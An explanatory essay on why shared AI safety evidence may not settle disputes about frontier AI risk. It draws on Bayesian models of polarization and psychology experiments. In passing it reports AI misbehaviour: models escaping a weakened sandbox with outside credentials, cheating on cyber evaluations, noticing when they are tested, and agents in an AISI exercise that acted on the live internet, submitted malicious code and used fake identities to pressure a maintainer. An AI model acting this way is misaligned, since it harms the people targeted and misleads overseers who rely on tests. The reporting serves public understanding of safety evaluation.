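# Does Shared Safety Evidence Settle Disputes About Frontier AI Risk?

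## What the evidence is and what people disagree about

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A current example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released in November 2026. The companies that build these models, government institutes and independent researchers test them for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and publish much of what they find. Shared safety evidence consists of the test results, red-team findings and incident reports that all sides of a dispute can read. People who read this evidence still disagree widely about how dangerous the models are. Whether more evidence would bring them closer depends partly on what they disagree about, which is often several things at once.

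### Tests, red teams and incidents

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do (its capability) or what it tends to do unprompted (its propensity). Anthropic measured a capability by checking how many of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities Mythos 5.2 could find again. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model found 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. To measure a propensity, the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment. In most scenarios, a model could finish the task only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

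A red-team finding is a failure or dangerous ability that people discover by deliberately trying to bring it out. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published an automated attack that generates "universal jailbreaks", inputs that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. AISI reported that the attack worked against the best-defended systems. An evaluation usually produces a rate, but a successful attack shows only that a failure is possible. When an attack fails, it may only be because the attackers ran out of time.

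Incident data are records of harm, or near-harm, that occurred when AI systems were in use or under test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) is one example. In July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a cyber exercise. In 10 of the exercise's 122 runs, AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

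Developers publish their own tests in system cards, long documents that accompany a new model. In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported cyber evaluations alongside attacks on the model's safeguards by internal and external red teams. Institutes and independent evaluators publish separately. In December 2025, AISI published a report covering two years of its tests. The non-profit evaluator METR gained access to the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

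Public databases of AI incidents define "incident" differently. The AI Incident Database indexes "harms or near harms", and its numbering had passed 1,800 by mid-November 2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news reports. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an "incident" as an event that caused actual harm and a "hazard" as one that could plausibly have done so. AISI's July case would most naturally be a hazard under the OECD's definitions and an incident under the AI Incident Database's.

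Neither collection measures how often AI causes harm. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) warned readers not to interpret the AI Incident Database that way. The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including a conspicuous cluster from Kosovo that appeared because Atherton had searched for incidents there.

### Who disagrees

One camp expects AI to surpass humans soon and sees a serious chance of catastrophe. Its best-known text is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In one of its outcomes, AI eventually destroys humanity (The Independent, *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*). Group members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think AI that can replace a company's best human researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down (*Q3.5 Timelines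 Update*). They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They think the companies are not on track to align such a system (make it pursue the goals its developers intend), and they call for a pause or a much slower pace.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among those who see AI as a powerful but normal technology, comparable to electricity. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they describe a long series of steps from a new capability to its effects on society. Someone has to turn the model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt, all of which takes time however fast the models improve. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so they want most policy effort to focus on deployment. Controlling AI does not look particularly hard to them,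 and they think people can do it without first solving alignment. They reject the label of sceptic because they expect AI to have profound, if gradual, effects. But they consider superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

A third group wants regulators to prioritize the harms AI already causes, and often regards talk of superintelligence as a distraction. The incident record contains many examples of these harms. Atherton sorted 27 of its 148 new entries under scams and impersonation, 12 under synthetic sexual imagery, and 11 under chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar risks. Two entries concern Americans whom police reportedly arrested by mistake after a facial-recognition match. Testing whether the newest model can attack a computer network has little bearing on these harms, because a scammer can clone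 a daughter's voice without a frontier model. The camps overlap, and many people worry about both present fraud and a future loss of control.

### Five questions inside one dispute

People who disagree about a safety finding may be disagreeing about what the test measured. AISI has found that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability. A score can therefore overstate or understate a model's skill. Surveys have the same problem. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of model use in a February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report and judged that the cited survey results were little evidence about overall risk, because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing.

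People also disagree about what a result implies outside the test. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most current benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that a high score does not show the ability the benchmark is named for. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk, explains that both sides accept a gap between scores and real-world usefulness but disagree about its size. In safety tests, Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being evaluated, and Anthropic conceded that this makes the model's behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. AISI said that it could not yet tell how likely the behaviour seen in its own incident is in other settings.

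People can agree on both of those points and still disagree about future models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long a person would need to do the tasks the model can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, noted that people strongly disagree about whether this measure will grow faster than exponentially, and that the choice can lead to vastly different predictions. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months. It then grows about a thousandfold in 40 months. If instead the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times add up to 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the extrapolated horizon is infinite by then. The two curves are hard to tell apart over the first few doublings.

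People also disagree about whether to trust the source. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents AISI investigated were a stunt to show off the power of the developers' tools. That suspicion is harder to sustain because AISI is not a developer and said it intended to have METR review the case independently. But a review by METR may not reassure readers who already distrust the whole field.

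Finally, people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recounted that the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its model Fable 5 three days after release because of a jailbreak. He thought it obvious that experts can jailbreak any model if they care enough, and he objected to treating that as grounds for withdrawal. Developers' own thresholds can raise similar disputes. Anthropic judged that a later model's biology results fell short of its next threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what number would have crossed the threshold.

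A hypothetical result shows how people can agree on one of these questions and disagree on another. A government institute reports that a new model completed a 30-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, while its predecessor succeeded in 1 of 10. Ana and Ben read the transcripts and agree on what the test measured: the model completed the attack six times, without cheating, on a network that nobody was defending.

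Ben does not doubt the count. He suspects that the institute publishes its most alarming results, and puts the chance that this one is typical at 60%. Ana says 90%. If it is typical, Ana gives a 50% chance that the ability carries over to real networks, having worked in hospitals where nobody watches the network at night. Ben expects alarms and staff to stop most attacks, and says 20%. If it does carry over, Ana thinks it 80% likely that successors will make such attacks cheap within two years, and Ben, who thinks the easy gains are over, says 40%. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps hold, so they multiply:

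- Ana: 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36
- Ben: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.048

Ana puts the chance that the finding points to a real danger soon at about 36%, and Ben puts it at about 5%. None of Ben's answers is eccentric on its own, and nobody disputes the test figures. Agreeing on an estimate wouldn't settle what to do either. If Ben raised his to 36%, he might still favour release because he expects defenders to use the model to close more security holes than attackers could exploit. He might also stay at 5% and support every restriction Ana wants, because he considers a 5% chance of an attack on hospitals too high.

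### How to measure disagreement

Researchers usually measure disagreement between two groups by asking each person for a number and calculating the gap between the groups' median answers. The groups converge if this gap shrinks after both see the same evidence, and polarize if it grows. The spread of answers within a group, such as the distance between the lowest and highest, shows how united the group is. Measuring disagreement over policy requires separate questions about which actions people would support.

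These measures can move in opposite directions, and the forecasts of three *AI 2027* authors are a small example. According to Asterisk, their median dates for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when the scenario came out in April 2025. By the joint statement later that year, they were 2030, 2033 and 2035. The middle date moved two years later, closer to the view of people who expect no such system soon, but the range widened from three years to five. The two camps were already close on policy. Both wanted transparency requirements for developers, independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers, although they disagreed "wildly" about the long-term future.

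A year later, in November 2026, the movement had reversed, and all the contributors to the AI Futures update forecast the automated researcher for 2027. That milestone comes before the one in the joint statement, so the dates are not directly comparable, but the group had clearly converged on shorter forecasts. It was also asking for a pause, which goes well beyond audits and transparency.

Whether two groups appear to converge can also depend on the scale used to compare them. Suppose that after a new finding, one group's median probability of catastrophe rises from 0.1% to 1% and another's rises from 20% to 25%. The gap between them grows from 19.9 to 24 percentage points, but the ratio falls from 200 to 25. A study could report polarization or convergence from the same answers, so it matters which scale the researchers chose and whether they chose it beforehand.

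### Two expectations

Those who publish safety evidence often hope that shared facts will help people agree. AISI wrote that it wanted its *Frontier AI Trends Report* to "promote a shared understanding among governments, industry, and the public". The UK government spoke of "putting hard numbers behind a discussion often driven by speculation" in its press release for the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This hope is sensible enough, because people rely on temperament and anecdote when nobody has measured anything, and a good measurement rules out some of their guesses.

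Some participants do change their minds this way. In 2025, Lifland and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, moved their forecasts later, partly because events were running behind their scenario. In August 2026, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more that November. METR then published estimates that, by the forecasters' reckoning, implied a speed-up of that size. The forecasters moved their forecasts much earlier and named METR's report as the largest single influence.

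The opposing view is that more facts give each side more to argue with, as the science-policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz has argued about environmental disputes. On this view, a new result can settle what a test measured and still reopen every other question, and a large record lets each side find results that suit it. Narayanan and Kapoor count "interpretations of evidence" as part of a worldview, and they note that the camps disagree even about what can be observed now, such as how fast AI is spreading through the economy. They also hold that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their position, because their position rests on obstacles outside the models. This is coherent, but it makes the capability results that carry the most weight in *AI 2027* largely irrelevant to Narayanan and Kapoor.

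The OECD's monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards by early December 2026. The OECD remarked that AI incidents seemed to be getting more media attention but had fallen as a share of all AI news, so the same record can easily support two different accounts.

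## When the same evidence should bring people together, and when it can drive them apart

Two people can read the same evidence and end up further apart without either having reasoned badly. Under Bayes' rule, the standard account of how a rational person revises a belief, shared evidence can narrow a disagreement or widen it. Which happens depends mostly on what each reader thinks the evidence means.

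### Two readers and one finding

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing new evidence. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 40% is odds of 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. In this form the rule is one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the person's odds after seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the person's belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

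Ana and Ben now consider a single claim, that a newly released model is dangerous in some sense they have agreed on. Ana puts the probability at 40% and Ben puts it at 10%. The developer then publishes an alarming test result. Both think such a result had an 80% chance if the model is dangerous and a 20% chance if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

- Ana: 2/3 × 4 = 8/3, or about 73%
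- Ben: 1/9 × 4 = 4/9, or about 31%

Both are now more worried, and they agree completely about what the result means, yet the gap between them has grown from 30 percentage points to 42. Ana's odds are still six times Ben's, because both multiplied their odds by the same number. That multiplication changes a probability near the middle of the scale by more percentage points than one near 0 or 100.

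With more results, the bunching favours agreement. Suppose five such findings are independent, meaning that once you know whether the model is dangerous, one result doesn't help you predict another. Together they multiply each person's odds by 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024, which takes both Ana and Ben above 99%.

Now change one thing. Ben thinks AI companies publish alarming results whether or not their models are dangerous, because alarm makes a product look powerful. If he thought such a result equally likely in both cases, his likelihood ratio would be 1 and he would stay at 10%. But he also suspects that a company with a truly dangerous model would sometimes keep quiet, for fear of regulators. He puts the chance of an alarming publication at 50% if the model is dangerous and 60% if it is harmless. His likelihood ratio is 5/6, and he falls from 10% to about 8.5%. Ana, who trusts the company,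 still rises to 73%. The gap is now 64 points, and it keeps growing if more results of the same kind arrive:

| Findings | Ana (ratio 4) | Ben if he agrees (ratio 4) | Gap in points | Ben if he distrusts (ratio 5/6) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% | 30 | 10% | 30 |
| 1 | 73% | 31% | 42 | 8.5% | 64 |
| 2 | 91% | 64% | 27 | 7.2% | 84 |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 10 | 6.0% | 92 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.1% | under 1 | 4.3% | 96 |

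Ben may be wrong about companies, but he has made no mistake in his reasoning. Nielsen and Stewart state the general condition in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. Evidence makes the more confident person more confident and the less confident person less confident exactly when the first person's likelihood ratio is above 1 and the second's is below 1. For a single claim, they use "polarization" only for this movement in opposite directions, so a growing gap alone doesn't count. The condition covers any finite body of evidence, since it can be treated as a single finding.

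Bayes' rule still limits how Ben can change his mind. Before the result comes out, the average of the beliefs he might end up with, weighted by how likely he thinks each is, must equal the 10% he holds now. So if an alarming result would slightly lower his estimate, the absence of one must raise it. With his figures, he should rise to about 12% if the company publishes nothing alarming. A sceptic who is reassured whatever the company publishes has broken the rule, and so has a pessimist who becomes more worried either way.

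### Endless evidence

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that supports the hope that shared facts produce agreement. Suppose two people begin with different probabilities and then watch the same endless stream of observations. If neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible, each is certain that their forecasts of the rest of the stream will merge, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities across all future events will shrink towards zero. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summed up the theorem by saying that rational people who are "not too opinionated" will agree given enough common data.

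It can take a lot of shared evidence to bring people together. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One starts out expecting 11% heads and the other 89%. Strictly, a related theorem covers a coin with one fixed bias, but the merging looks the same. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by only about one percentage point, but their probabilities still differ by 23 points on the question where they disagree most. Readers of safety evidence rarely get hundreds of comparable observations before a newer model replaces the one they were arguing about.

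Nielsen and Stewart point out that the condition about zero probabilities also assumes a good deal of agreement from the start, and that rationality does not require it. They stress that the theorem concerns what each person is certain will happen, which is weaker than a guarantee that it will. Some participants in the AI debate may well violate this condition. Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence as impossible on some definitions. Taken literally, that means prior odds of zero, which stay at zero when multiplied by any likelihood ratio.

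A more serious difficulty is that Blackwell and Dubins showed agreement about the stream of evidence, while people mostly care about the underlying facts. Ana and Ben could come to agree that eight of the next ten models will fail a certain test, but never agree on whether failing it means a model is dangerous. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that for every standard model of learning in which people are sure how to interpret the signals, some vanishingly small amount of doubt about their meaning is enough to prevent agreement about the underlying facts.

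In a safety-test version of Acemoglu and colleagues' central example, Ana and Ben watch an endless series of tests on one model. Ana is nearly certain that such tests give the right answer 80% of the time, while Ben is nearly certain that the figure is 78%. Each allows only a tiny margin around that figure and a very small probability that the tests are noise. Suppose that, in the long run, 80% of the tests raise an alarm. Ana expected that rate from a dangerous model, so she becomes almost sure that the model is dangerous. Ben expected 78%, and after an endless series he can't attribute the difference to chance. He concludes that the tests are probably noise and returns to his prior. If the rate had been 78%, Ben would have become almost sure that the model is dangerous, and Ana would have dismissed the tests as noise. Acemoglu and colleagues show that two people who start with probabilities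 of one third and two thirds end up at least about 33 percentage points apart, whatever the long-run rate. Before the tests begin, each is almost sure that they will learn the truth and that the other will not.

The mechanism behind this is familiar, though it looks contrived here. People suspect a secret weapons programme if inspectors find radioactive residue at three sites in a country, but they suspect the detector if the residue turns up in every building. Agreement survives if the probabilities people assign to frequencies fall off very quickly as the frequencies get more surprising, as in a bell curve, and can fail if they fall off slowly. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that when the doubt is small, beliefs come close together and stay close for a long time before they part, which is a reason not to worry too much about the infinite case.

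Ben might react to AI companies in the same way. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that a company reports honestly, with the 80% and 20% figures from before, and a 50% chance that it seeks publicity and publishes an alarming result 90% of the time regardless. One alarming result then has a likelihood ratio of (0.8 + 0.9)/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 1.5, and lifts Ben from 10% to 15%. After five alarming results from that company, the combined ratio is (0.8⁵ + 0.9⁵)/(0.2⁵ + 0.9⁵), which is still about 1.5. He remains at 15%, because he would expect an unbroken run of alarms from a company that wants attention. Ana, who has no such doubt, is at 99.9%. Ordinary uncertainty about the company's motives is enough to stop the evidence from accumulating for Ben, even though he has no theory that companies hide real danger.

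*Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) reports a related limit: when experts may have reasons to misrepresent what they know, data can expose their false opinions only where it would also bring Bayesian observers to agree. When experts have no such incentives, data can expose false opinions even where the observers would not come to agree.

### Near misses and side questions

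Ana and Ben's quarrel over the company's motives is about a side question, one that doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous but affects how to read the evidence. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) works out when side questions can drive people apart. It assumes that two people differ only in their starting beliefs and agree on everything else, including how probable each piece of evidence is in each situation. If the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, their beliefs must move in the same direction. If the evidence also depends on the answer to a side question, their beliefs can move in opposite directions.

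One of their examples involves biased researchers. Alice gives an 80% chance that the death penalty deters murder, and a 20% chance that most experts think so. Bob's figures are the reverse. Both assume that 90% of studies reach the true answer when the experts are right, but only half do when the experts are wrong, because of the experts' bias. They then read two studies, one for deterrence and one against. Both already think the experts are probably wrong, and conflicting results are what they would expect from a biased field, so Alice rises to about 88% and Bob falls to about 12%. A reader who believes that AI safety researchers are mostly alarmists, or mostly in the pay of developers, can respond to mixed findings in the same way.

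Such cases are possible but not typical. Jern and colleagues simulated two people using randomly drawn probabilities, 20,000 times for each setting, and the two diverged in 5% to 12% of trials. They also ran an experiment in which 417 people considered a fictional medical diagnosis and two contradictory test results. Participants were more likely to become surer of their first opinion when the probabilities implied that they should, but many did not follow this pattern. The psychologists themselves concede that this support is qualified.

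Two people can also move apart without their camps moving apart. If every sceptic who becomes calmer is matched by another who becomes more worried, the camps stay where they are. Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, asked when a whole population splits, so that people whose belief in a claim starts high tend to raise it and people whose belief starts low tend to lower it. In their model, the new evidence has to be equivocal, meaning that the answer to a side question determines whether it counts for or against the claim. It also has to resemble the evidence on which people formed their views.

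Benoît and Dubra illustrate this with a study in which Plous (1991) gave supporters and opponents of nuclear deterrence an article about a false alarm that had put American forces on higher alert for three minutes before officials recognised the error. Supporters became more convinced that deterrence makes the country safer, and opponents more convinced that it doesn't. Benoît and Dubra think both groups may have reasoned well. Most participants already knew of the incident. Those who care most about whether safeguards catch errors had found it reassuring and become supporters, while those who care most about whether errors happen at all had become opponents. More detail about the same kind of near miss strengthened each group's existing view.

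AISI's incident of July 2026, in which a project maintainer rejected the worst of the agents' attempts, has the same structure. People who worry chiefly about what models attempt will see a bad sign, while people who think human checks are what count will see that the check held. If most readers have followed earlier near misses, they have already divided on that side question, and Benoît and Dubra's result predicts that the next incident will divide them further. Benoît and Dubra expect this to be especially likely among experts who know the same evidence and still disagree, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that specialists will settle the matter first.

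Their model also implies that unfamiliar evidence should not drive the camps apart. Suppose insurers began publishing what they pay out for damage caused by AI agents. People would still argue over the figures, but they would be arguing about a different side question, such as which losses companies bother to insure. Someone's answer to that has little to do with which camp they were in before, so the figures might move individuals in opposite directions without driving the camps as a whole apart.

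Benoît and Dubra assume that everyone had the same prior before their private experiences diverged, and that the side question does not by itself bear on the main one. Under these assumptions people eventually agree, although any single mixed result can still push those with strong opinions further apart. AI safety fits the assumptions only partly, because views on whether people can contain a misbehaving model are close to being views on whether the model is dangerous. Experimental support for the theory is also modest, because the experiments Benoît and Dubra cite were not designed to test it.

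### Evidence that is easier to read one way

Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, objects that all these models leave out the fact that people can often predict which way their own opinions will go. Someone who decides to spend a year reading only the gloomiest writers on AI can expect to finish the year gloomier. A standard Bayesian can't expect this because, as with Ben, the average of the beliefs he might end up with has to equal the belief he has now. So either predictable drift is irrational, or the standard model lacks something.

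Dorst thinks it lacks ambiguous evidence, meaning evidence that leaves a rational person unsure how to respond. His example is a string of letters with gaps that may or may not complete to a word. If you find a word, you know the string has a completion. If you don't, you can't tell whether there is none or you missed it, so you stay near 50%. Your confidence rises a lot when you succeed and falls only a little when you fail, so your average confidence rises over many strings. You can still expect each search to make you more accurate.

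Checking a safety evaluation for flaws is a search of this kind. A sceptic who finds that a model cheated on a test has a clear reason to discount the score, but one who finds no flaw still wonders whether a better statistician would have found one. If sceptics check the alarming reports and pessimists check the reassuring ones, the two groups will drift apart over the years, even though each check was worth doing. Dorst gives up the standard assumption that a rational person always knows what the evidence supports. That seems right for AI evaluations, since even the institutes that run them are often unsure what a score shows. The argument also suggests an easy remedy, which is for each side to check the reports that support its own view.

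### Findings that share a flaw

The result in the table, with both readers above 99%, depends on the five findings being independent. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise assume that signals are independent once the truth is known. AI safety findings often aren't independent, because researchers reuse the same benchmarks and run them on the same few models. Given the cheating that AISI found, scores from its different cyber evaluations may share a fault. A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of evaluation, which could affect every behavioural test at once. In incident databases, several entries can reflect one person's search, like the cluster from Kosovo.

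Suppose Ben thinks there is a 20% chance, whether or not the model is dangerous, that a set of tests shares a flaw that would make every one of them come out alarming. If the model is harmless, the whole set still has at least a 20% chance of coming out alarming. If the model is dangerous, that chance is at most 100%. The likelihood ratio for the entire set is therefore at most 1/0.2 = 5, however many tests it contains. If Ben starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, these tests can't raise his estimate above 36%. An alarming result from a test that could not have the same flaw, such as one that other people built from scratch with different methods, would move him further.

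A long list of similar results can be much weaker evidence than its length suggests. This is also true of reassuring results. A hundred clean behavioural tests do little to reassure someone who suspects that the model recognised all of them as tests.

### Settling the meaning first

Benoît and Dubra conclude that giving people information about the side question would often be better than giving them more direct evidence on the main one. For the distrustful Ben in the table, an audit of which results companies publish and which they hold back would be more useful than a sixth alarming finding. If the audit persuaded him that companies publish whatever they find, his likelihood ratio would go from 5/6 to 4, and the five findings he has already read would put him at 99% instead of 4%.

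If this is right, agreeing beforehand on what a result means should matter more than the number of results. Researchers could check this by asking people on each side, before a test is run, how likely an alarming outcome is if the model is dangerous and how likely it is if the model isn't. Dividing the first figure by the second gives each side's likelihood ratio. Where the two ratios are close and well above 1, a handful of independent alarming results should bring the two sides' percentages together, even if the first result widens the gap, as it did for Ana and Ben. Where the ratios fall on opposite sides of 1, every further alarming result should drive the two sides further apart. Forecasters already do something similar when they look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view of a larger question. Developers and governments can apply the same idea to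 decisions by agreeing in advance what action a result will require.

The prediction would fail if people who wrote down similar ratios still changed their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the result, perhaps because they revised their view of the test once they knew which side it favored. Honest differences of interpretation would not explain that, and the older suspicion that somebody is reasoning badly would look much more plausible.

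## What experiments show about how the public responds to evidence

Psychologists and political scientists have spent nearly fifty years testing whether people interpret evidence to fit what they already believe. The early experiments suggested that seeing the same facts often makes opponents disagree more. Larger experiments with control groups have since found that both sides usually change their views in the same direction, though only slightly and often only briefly. Most of this work concerns topics such as the death penalty and gun control. The experiments on AI are fewer and weaker.

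### The death-penalty experiment

The best-known evidence that shared facts can divide people comes from *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). They proposed that people accept welcome evidence at face value and look for flaws in unwelcome evidence, which they called biased assimilation. If so, two camps that read the same mixed evidence might each become more convinced of their own view.

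Guess and Coppock (2020), two political scientists who later repeated the experiment, describe the procedure. The psychologists surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm, consistent views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. They made up two studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, with opposite results. Each student read a card with the result of one study and rated how far it had changed their mind. A second card described the study's method and some criticisms of it. The student then judged how good the study was, wrote an essay explaining why, and rated again how far their mind had changed. They then repeated these steps with the other study.

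Students who supported the death penalty rated the quality of the study that found deterrence at 1.5, on a scale from −8 to 8, and the other study at −1.6. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. By the end, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents 1.7 points further against. Both groups reported moving towards a study's result when they had seen only the result, but once they had read the method and the criticisms, each group reported moving towards its own side, whichever study it was.

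Lord and colleagues asked students how much their attitudes had changed instead of comparing their attitudes before and after. This weakens their finding, because someone who has just written an essay defending a view may well feel surer of it without having changed their attitude. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization on capital punishment when they asked people to report their own change. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after has found polarization.

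The experiment also had no control group. All 48 students read one study on each side, so nobody could tell how they would have responded to different evidence, or to none. When Guess and Coppock put 118 people through the same procedure online, supporters reported moving 2.6 points in favour and opponents 3.1 points against. This replicated the 1979 result, and it replicated biased assimilation too, since both groups again gave lower ratings to the study they disliked. But people can still learn from a study they rate poorly, and a low rating isn't necessarily a sign of bias, because a surprising result is a fair reason to suspect the method.

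### The backfire effect and parallel movement

A bolder claim later became popular, that correcting a false belief can strengthen it. It came from five experiments that the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran with American undergraduates in 2005 and 2006. Students read a realistic news article in which a politician made a dubious claim, such as one about the Iraq war, and some versions of the article included a correction. In two of the five experiments, the correction increased belief in the claim among students whose politics already inclined them to accept it. Many journalists took this "backfire effect" to be the normal response to facts.

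Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, argued that his own results never supported the claim that misperceptions last because corrections backfire and strengthen them. He also argued that later research has shown backfire to be extremely rare. Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for it on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarized issues where they thought backfire was likely, but found no correction that produced it.

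In the main part of their project, *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018), Guess and Coppock included the control groups that the 1979 experiment lacked. They randomly assigned people to different evidence on three issues and tested whether supporters and opponents changed their views in opposite directions. Of their 24 estimates, 23 were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 of the 24 were statistically significant.

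The death-penalty experiment is the most useful of the three because its materials came from the 1979 study. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, a later correction notice that changed several figures but no conclusions, puts the number of participants at 686. Some people read two studies that found deterrence, some read two that found the opposite, and others read a mixture. On a seven-point scale, supporters' estimated belief in deterrence was about 4.4 after reading two studies against it and 5.4 after reading two studies for it. For opponents, the estimates were about 2.2 and 3.2. Each side moved by one point, and the gap between them was 2.2 points in both cases.

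In parallel movement, both sides shift in the same direction by about the same amount, so the gap between them remains. This is easy to mistake for polarization because the two camps disagree as much after reading the same evidence as they did before, and an observer may conclude that nobody listened. The gap between Ana and Ben, measured in odds, also stayed the same when they agreed on what an alarming result meant.

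Evidence sometimes narrowed the gap between supporters and opponents. Guess and Coppock ran their gun-control experiment on 2,122 Americans about ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Among people who had earlier favoured stricter laws, 93% of those shown no evidence still favoured them. Seeing evidence that such laws don't work lowered that support by about 8 percentage points. Among earlier opponents, the same evidence lowered support by only about 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, though their support was already low, at 19%, and had less room to fall. Views on specific gun policies barely moved in either group.

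The third experiment, on the minimum wage, produced one contrary result. People who watched two older presenters argue opposite sides gave more widely scattered answers afterwards than people who watched neutral videos. Guess and Coppock note that this could happen without anyone moving against the evidence, if some people changed their views more than others. The result is still a reason for caution, because the public usually gets mixed evidence.

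Group averages can also hide individuals whose views become more extreme. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that a few people go from a moderate view to a more extreme one after reading mixed evidence. They separated these people from those who start out neutral and then form an opinion, which earlier work had also counted as polarization. In *Contested science*, 11.9% of participants became more extreme in their views on climate change and 8.8% on nanotechnology. On nanotechnology, almost all of them had begun with a strong belief in its benefits, whereas on climate change their initial views spanned the whole range.

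### Why corrected beliefs don't add up to agreement

Even if people generally accept corrections, many false beliefs last for decades. Nyhan attributes this partly to the effects of corrections wearing off. After Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States. By 2012, the share who accepted this had returned to its earlier level, even though the rumour had been refuted unusually clearly. A correction is usually issued once, while politicians and sympathetic media may repeat the original claim for years.

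Corrections also rarely reach the people who need them. In the weeks before the 2016 US election, fewer than half of the Americans who visited an untrustworthy website also visited a major fact-checking site. Among those who read an article that fact-checkers had examined, only 3% read the fact-check. A system card of several hundred pages is unlikely to reach a larger share of its intended readers, and most people who hear of an alarming safety finding will never see the document it came from.

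People can also accept a fact without changing their opinion. In Guess and Coppock's death-penalty experiment, replacing two studies against deterrence with two in favour raised belief in deterrence by a full point among both supporters and opponents, but raised support for the death penalty by only about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. Nyhan describes people who accept new figures and then assign blame to suit their politics. Two readers could likewise agree on what the AI agents did in AISI's July incident, yet one could blame the models and the other the institute for leaving them a way onto the internet.

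### More knowledge, wider gaps

Surveys raise a harder problem for the hope that a better-informed public would agree. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, asked 1,540 US adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They also tested people's scientific knowledge and skill with numbers, and asked about their values. People who respected social rank and disliked interference with individual choices rated the risk at 3.15 on average, compared with 7.4 among people who favoured equality and collective action.

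This gap was largest among the people who knew most. Concern rose slightly with knowledge in the egalitarian group (a correlation of 0.08) and fell slightly in the other (−0.12). The same pattern appeared in answers about nuclear power. These correlations are tiny, and knowledge accounts for only about 1% of the variation within each group. Their direction still counts against the theory that ignorance caused the gap, because the gap should then have shrunk as knowledge increased.

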